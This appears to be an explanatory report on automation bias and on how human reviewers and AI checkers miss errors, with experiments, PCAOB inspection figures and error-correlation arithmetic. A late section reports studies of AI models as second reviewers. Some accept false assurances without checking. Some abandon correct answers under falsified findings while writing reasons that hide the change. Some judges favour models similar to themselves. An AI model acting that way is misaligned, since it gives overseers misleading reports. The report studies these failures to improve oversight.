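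When participants saw no accuracy rate, the loan application raised the weight they gave the algorithm's advice from 0.53 to 0.72 but hardly changed the weight they gave the agent's. A general preference for a lower, more cautious figure on a loan form doesn't explain this, because it would have raised both. In a follow-up experiment, people asked to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people asked to be accurate did. This is the best evidence for the prediction that accountable people cite a machine because it looks impartial.

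This evidence is limited because Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the effect, and the loan application created only slightly more pressure to justify the advice, with average ratings of 3.82 compared with 3.44 on a seven-point scale. As in the patent experiment, the advice was also always a fixed percentage below the participant's first estimate, so the results can't show whether accountable people would have rejected bad advice.

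Whether an answer is safe to cite depends on who will read the file. Auditors might find an AI tool's answer harder to defend if they expect an inspector to challenge a figure from a system that nobody on the team can explain. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which people discounted algorithms' advice, especially when the risk of an inspection was high.

### Auditors who know what the partner wants

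The partner in charge of an audit is usually the first person to read an auditor's work. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment that varied what this partner wanted. In the experiment, 84 auditors assessed a client's goodwill, the amount a company has paid for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. If the business has since lost value, the company has to reduce the goodwill and report a loss. The client saw no need to do so, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in its analysis that made the business look more valuable than it was.

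Some auditors read that the partner thought previous audits had been too sceptical, and others read that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' data analysis tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors whose tool was described as sophisticated gave more weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference. The description had no effect when the partner wanted more scepticism.

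The planted errors were in the client's analysis, not the tool's output, so the experiment didn't test whether auditors follow a tool when it is wrong. It suggests that an impressive tool can make it easier for auditors to reach the conclusion a superior wants. Every auditor knew the partner's view, so without a comparison group that didn't, the experiment couldn't show whether the sceptical partner improved auditors' judgement or the other partner made it worse.

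Knowing a supervisor's opinion can mislead people even when no AI tool is involved. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated an interviewer's performance. Those who were accountable and knew that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly gave harsher and less accurate ratings than the other groups. Having a senior colleague check a reviewer's work could therefore make an AI's errors harder to catch if the reviewer knows that the colleague already agrees with the AI.

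Accountability may also make people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions are accurate, as Brown (1999) found in *Do the Right Thing*. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials before agencies adopt new forms of it.

### Reminders of responsibility and warnings about errors

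Many organisations do little more than remind staff that the decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared such a reminder with a warning about errors. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard that rated job applicants. In each of two tasks, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. Each task contained three planted errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

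A control group read only how the dashboard worked. The responsibility group also read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The third group read that an AI had produced the assessments, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information before deciding.

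The warning about errors increased checking, measured by time spent, clicks and pages visited. The reminder of responsibility did not, even though it came before the decision, when accountability is supposed to work best.

Both messages told people to verify the dashboard, so the different reasons they gave probably explain the difference in results. A warning that similar systems have failed gives people something to look for, while a legal duty may sound like a formality. But the responsibility message combined several elements, and with only about 31 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants, but this is another correlation, and capable participants may simply have done both.

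Other research also favours specific warnings. *Check the box!* describes an experiment on two-person crews, from Skitka's 1998 report, in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify. It also cites experiments on industrial control in which people who had seen a system fail during training later relied on it less. Airports give officers similar practice by inserting threat images.

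### US audit inspections

US auditors already face an outside check on their methods. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit US-listed companies, every year if they have at least 100 such clients and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits to see whether the firm gathered enough suitable evidence for its opinion on the client's accounts or financial controls. The public report lists the audits that fell short in Part I.A, and the share of inspected audits listed there is the firm's deficiency rate.

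The rates fell sharply for inspections carried out in 2025. The figures for individual firms come from *AI* (Jenkins, 2026), an article on a corporate law site.

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 16% | 9% |
| Deloitte | 14% | 9% |

EY's rate had been 37% in 2023. The firm told the news site CFO Dive that the improvement was the "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and talent, including wider use of AI and analytics. It had also removed unnecessary steps, concentrated on the main risks, and spent more on training and pay. All of these might have helped, and EY's statement does not separate out the effect of AI.

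CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (September 2026) questions whether audits improved this much. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm, and the number found deficient at EY fell from about 18 to 3. The article puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. It gives the four firms' combined deficiency rate for 2025 as 8%, although their individual rates average 9%. Both figures are well below the 14% to 17% it projects from earlier trends.

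According to the article, the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. In 2025 the PCAOB published a study of the firms' improvement along with their results, but in 2026 it did not explain a much larger improvement. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms can challenge a draft report privately, so the board or the SEC may have removed some findings. The article describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

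Some evidence suggests that the rates were falling before the board's new chair took office in February 2026. In a speech at the end of 2025, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*, a PCAOB board member reported that preliminary results showed fewer deficiencies at the largest firms. The board member did not say how many fewer, and the regulator was already under political pressure, so both explanations could be partly right. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits.

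Even if every figure is sound, a lower deficiency rate doesn't mean that auditors catch more AI errors. Suppose a firm's tools once produced 100 wrong outputs a year and its auditors caught 70 of them, leaving 30. The firm then buys better tools that produce only 20 a year, and its auditors, who now check less, catch 5 and leave 15. Half as many errors reach the audit files, although the auditors' detection rate has fallen from 70% to 25%.

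Inspectors also judge the evidence in the file, where an omission error may leave no trace. If a summary leaves out a contract and nobody reads the original, the inspector may see a summary that looks complete and has an auditor's signature. According to Jenkins, the 2025 results don't reflect the generative and agentic AI tools that EY introduced in 2026.

### What regulators and the profession tell auditors

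In the same speech, the PCAOB speaker praised AI's ability to analyse whole populations of transactions but warned that it may threaten auditors' scepticism and judgement, and that auditors may trust its outputs too much. The speaker also asked firms to schedule enough staff time and to support teams that need more time, even if this makes the audit report late. That advice may help more than the warning, because auditors who worry about AI errors still need time to look for them.

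In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, issued guidance on AI in audits. The guidance makes the partner in charge responsible for understanding the tools, confirming that the firm has approved them and making sure staff use them correctly, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). Jennifer Burns, the institute's chief auditor, said that "ultimately, the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion."

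Such statements establish who will take the blame, which matters to investors and courts. But in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more. Requiring a firm to approve its tools is sensible, but it could also make a tool's answer safer for auditors to cite. A firm could reduce that risk by asking auditors to record what they checked independently, and by treating reasonable decisions to overrule the tool as leniently as reasonable decisions to follow it.

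### Deciding first and explanations

Changing the review process may reduce deference more than changing who is held accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task and the interface as well as with accountability. Two common proposals are to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer and to provide explanations with the AI's answers. Three experiments described earlier give comparable figures.

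| Change | Who took part | Wrong AI outputs followed without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Radiologists rating mammograms | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Adding a heatmap | Factory workers checking circuit boards | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Adding a heatmap | Radiologists reading chest X-rays | 42.3% | 49.2% |

That comparison is approximate because the second figure for deciding first is the share of cases in which radiologists abandoned their own correct rating.

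Research summarised by Liu and Gao found that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces overreliance, but the effect in the mammogram experiment was small. A first answer shows what a reviewer thinks, but it doesn't make the reviewer look at the evidence again when the AI disagrees. Deciding first also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help. For long documents, this would remove much of the benefit of an AI summary. An office could instead require reviewers to decide first on a random sample of files, which would also show how often the tool leads them to change a correct decision.

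The heatmaps had opposite effects on the factory workers and the radiologists, perhaps because they were easier to verify on a circuit board. Liu and Gao cite evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A factory worker could compare the highlighted part with a picture of a faultless board, while a radiologist still had to decide what a highlighted shadow was.

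Explanations that reviewers can't check may also increase their reliance on bad advice, as reminding auditors of their strengths might. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. The human and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

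An AI assistant could also give reasons its answer might be wrong when its user seems too trusting. Srinivasan (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The assistant explained why its answer might be right when a user's trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Pauses to make people think also reduced overreliance.

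These are the best results and may not be typical. The method responds to the user's trust, not to whether the answer is correct, which the assistant can't determine for certain. If an auditor rightly distrusts a wrong valuation, the assistant will argue for it. The method should therefore help most when people's trust is a poor guide to whether the AI is right, and could do harm when an experienced reviewer's doubts are well founded.

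### Highlighting possible errors

Another approach is to mark the passages that a reviewer should check. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and MIT. In it, 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT. For one group, highlighting marked correct passages, possible errors and omissions. For a second, it marked only possible errors and omissions. A third group saw no highlighting.

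The fullest highlighting helped people detect more errors and omissions but slowed their work. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, thought that marking only errors and omissions best balanced detection and speed, but gives no detection rates or times, so a firm can't tell whether the improvement would be worth the extra hours. The result is still useful because the participants were professionals working with a language model's text, and because the highlighting covered omissions, which other remedies often don't reveal.

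The three groups did not differ in how strongly they agreed that they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people kept overestimating their ability to spot mistakes, but equal agreement doesn't show that anyone was overconfident. The result may mean that highlighting helps only while it is on the page, in which case reviewers would do no better when they went back to unmarked text.

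The highlighting came from a hypothetical tool, and a real one would miss some errors. Reviewers might then read the unmarked passages less carefully. Suppose they catch 50% of errors in plain text, but with highlighting catch 90% of the marked errors and only 30% of the unmarked ones. They would catch 78% of all errors if the tool marks 80% of them, but only 42% if it marks 20%, which is worse than with no highlighting. A firm could test for this by planting unmarked errors, as airports could with threat images.

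## Do reviewers who share a tool miss the same errors?

Organisations often have several people check the same work, which helps only if they make different mistakes. The same is true of a reviewer and a tool.

In an invented example, three reviewers check a file, and each catches 70% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, an error gets past all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now give them all the same tool. Suppose that on a share *b* of cases all three defer to the same wrong output, and that they check the rest as before. The share of errors that escape is

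$$b + (1-b) \times 0.027$$

| Share of cases where all three defer (*b*) | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 42% |

When *b* is 40%, adding a fourth reviewer with the same tool lowers the escape rate by only about one percentage point.

Some of this damage comes from weaker checking by each person. At 40%, each reviewer catches only 42% of errors. Three such reviewers would let about 20% of errors through if their mistakes were unrelated. That share rises to 42% because they all miss the same errors, and an office that tested its reviewers one at a time wouldn't notice the increase.

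The example also leaves out how a tool can help reviewers. Suppose all the reviewers defer to a wrong output on 5% of errors (*b* = 5%), and the tool raises each reviewer's detection rate to 90% on the rest. A single reviewer would then miss 14.5% of errors instead of 30%, but three reviewers together would miss 5.1% instead of 2.7%.

### One class of error that nobody checks

People's mistakes are often scattered, while a tool may fail on every case of one kind. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 false claims of ten kinds, 100 of each. Without a tool, officials miss 15% of each kind, or 150 claims in total. With a new tool, they miss all 100 claims supported by foreign-currency invoices, which the tool misreads, but catch the other 900.

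The tool gives fraudsters a sure way to avoid detection, even though it looks like an improvement. Any false claim used to have an 85% chance of failing, but one with a foreign invoice now always succeeds, and anyone who learns this can exploit it. Once such claims make up more than 15% of all false claims, the office misses more false claims than it did without the tool. If it then trains a new tool on its own findings, claims with foreign invoices will look unusually honest. This is a feedback loop like that of the Dutch blacklist, but in the opposite direction.

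### When everyone uses the same ranking

A more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if nobody exploits it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed a mathematical model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

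They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm can do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used their own rankings. When the firms share a list, the second to choose gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If that firm makes its own ranking instead, it can often hire the top candidate on it, who may be better.

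The model is about hiring, but two safety inspectors who each visit the riskiest site still available face a similar problem. The model does not directly cover several people checking the same file.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that this loss has a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, they extended the earlier model, which Jon Kleinberg co-wrote, to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. They find this reassuring, but an inspectorate might not if it meant finding only half the violations it could have found. Half is the worst case, though, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

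The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking be more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. A tool that consistently ranks one kind of dangerous site below safe ones breaks this condition, which weakens the guarantee. If the violation is bad enough, there is no limit on the loss. The guarantee is therefore weakest for blind spots like the one in the tax example.

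### Two people watching the same aid

Skitka tested whether a second person prevents automation bias by having 144 students do simulated flight tasks, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews. They used the same kind of aid as in Skitka's first experiment, and it again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems.

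Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. A second person made no significant difference to either. If the two people had watched independently, each as attentively as a student working alone, pairs should have made about 1.5 fewer omission errors than lone students. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large.

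This supports the idea that a second person with the same aid may add little, but it doesn't show why. Both students may have relied on the aid, each may have left the watching to the other, or the multiplication may have kept the co-pilot too busy. No crew worked without the aid, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Working in a group can therefore increase errors even when people don't share a faulty tool.

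The experiment also tested training and prompts. Some crews were told they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Only the lesson about errors had a significant effect. Crews who had that lesson made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.31 for crews told they must verify and 3.84 for crews told they could.

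Nothing reduced omission errors. This is unsurprising for the prompt, which appeared only when the aid gave an instruction and so couldn't alert anyone to an event the aid had missed.

Another study in the report suggests why commission errors happen. Seventy students read about an aircraft emergency in which a computer and the gauges indicated that different engines had failed. The text gave both readings and the reliability of each source. Students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulations had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than having looked and still believed the aid. If so, a second reviewer is more likely to help by starting from the original evidence than by reading a file that the first reviewer built around the tool's output.

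### Would a different tool make different mistakes?

An office could give its second reviewer a different tool. This would work best if the two tools failed on different cases, but language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

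Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy across 130 models (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). Buying the best tools from two competing vendors may therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair, *k* models are worth about

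$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be reasonable readings.

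Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, from small ones to some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. An office that compared its tools only two at a time might therefore underestimate the share of errors they all miss.

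It may be more useful to choose a second tool for its accuracy than for its difference from the first. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

This simplifies an equation that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts a second way.

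Here is what the same correlations would mean for two invented checkers:

| Share each checker misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |

Raising both checkers' detection rates from 70% to 80% removes more shared misses than switching to a different model family, and nearly as many as making their errors completely independent. Using different tools still helps a little in this example, as long as the new tool is no less accurate.

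These studies used short questions with known answers, and none tested models on audit files or patent applications. They also compared language models only with each other. An ultrasonic reading or a keyword search probably shares fewer errors with a language model than a second language model does, because it works differently.

### An AI as the second reviewer

An AI that checks another AI's work may also make errors because it accepts claims without checking them. In Liu and Gao's experiment, which covered 16,572 audits of computer code by 11 model configurations, false assurances cut detection by up to 19 percentage points. The experiment also tested why false assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers when they contained a false alarm, but in only 28% when they contained a false assurance. When the researchers asked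 it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually identify a false assurance, but often didn't check. Skitka reached a similar conclusion about students monitoring gauges.

Changing the instructions again did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the code used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% and a second model's from 78% to 84%, though the second gain could also be due to chance. An office that uses an AI second reviewer should therefore have it check the first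 tool's claims separately, especially claims that nothing is wrong, before it gives an overall judgement.

An AI reviewer may also defer to people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, a small pilot from August 2026, gave four Claude models a false finding after they had answered questions about medical images. The models abandoned between 8% and 83% of their initially correct answers when the finding came from a software tool, and between 77% and 89% when it came as a statement attributed to a radiologist.

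Each model had only 13 to 18 correct answers that could change to wrong ones, and it received the two kinds of finding in different ways, so the radiologist's name may not be the cause. But the models' written reasons almost never mentioned the disagreement, and often cited the image to support the new, wrong answer. To a manager reading them, those reasons would look like an independent second opinion.

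AI reviewers also tend to be generous to models that make the same mistakes as they do. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and models more similar to the marker got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained some of this, but the relationship remained after adjusting for it. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, but 67% from a Llama model that was more accurate on the same questions.

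### People share blind spots too

The 2.7% figure at the start of this section assumes that human reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is too generous. Colleagues learn from the same manuals, use the same checklists and find the same cases hard. If every inspector in an office learned to look for corrosion only at the joints, three inspectors checking the same beam would all miss rust in the middle. It is therefore fairer to compare reviewers who share a tool with reviewers who took the same training course than with fully independent ones.

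Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same sentences were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. People's errors overlapped a lot, but less than the models' did. The estimate probably overstates people's independence, because it counts an answer as wrong only when it differs from what most people said, so an error that most people share counts as correct. It also treats the people as interchangeable, which would hide any groups who share a habit.

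There is reason to expect reviewers to miss more of the same errors when they rely on a shared tool, but these figures can't show how many more because they compare people with models. An office needs a comparison of the same people working with and without the tool.

### Random re-checks without the tool

The random re-checks suggested earlier can reveal errors that reviewers share, provided that the person re-checking works without the tool and the sample includes files that it did not flag. Suppose that a share *s* of all files contain a certain kind of error that got through, and that the person re-checking catches a share *d* of such errors. The number of re-checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

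$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - sd)}$$

This is roughly 3 divided by *sd*. If the person catches 70% of these errors, the numbers are:

| Share of files with the error | Re-checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42 |
| 5% | 85 |
| 1% | 427 |
| 0.1% | 4,279 |

Re-checks are therefore a practical way to find common errors, but finding rare ones this way takes much more work. At 20 hours a file, 427 re-checks would take one person about five years. A single example may also look like an ordinary slip, and the office would need about 900 re-checks for a 95% chance of finding three. If ten regional offices each re-checked 43 files, each would have only about a 26% chance of finding the error, but together they would have a good chance, so they should pool their results.

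An office that suspects where the errors are can avoid most of this re-checking. Suppose 2% of the tax office's files include foreign invoices, and half of those files, or 1% of all files, contain an error that got through. Sampling only files with foreign invoices would reduce the number of re-checks from 427 to 7. The office still needs the random sample to find errors that nobody suspects, though it won't reveal errors that the person re-checking would also miss.

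An audit firm can detect some of the errors its AI tools share without having a person recheck the work. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. A firm could similarly ask its tools whether a contract contains a renewal option and, separately, whether it contains none. If two tools answer yes to both questions, they have made the same error. The test misses the error if both tools answer both questions wrongly, because those answers don't contradict each other.

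It isn't clear whether any agency has measured the correlation among its reviewers' errors. The override rates at the Federal Reserve and the count of weak banks that the FDIC's models missed don't show whether two examiners would overlook the same problem.

An agency could measure this by planting 100 errors in a set of files and having two reviewers check them separately using the same tool. If each reviewer missed 30, they would both miss about 9 of the same errors if their mistakes were unrelated. If they both missed the same 22, the correlation would be about 0.6. Repeating the test with pairs of reviewers who don't have the tool would show how much of that correlation came from the tool.
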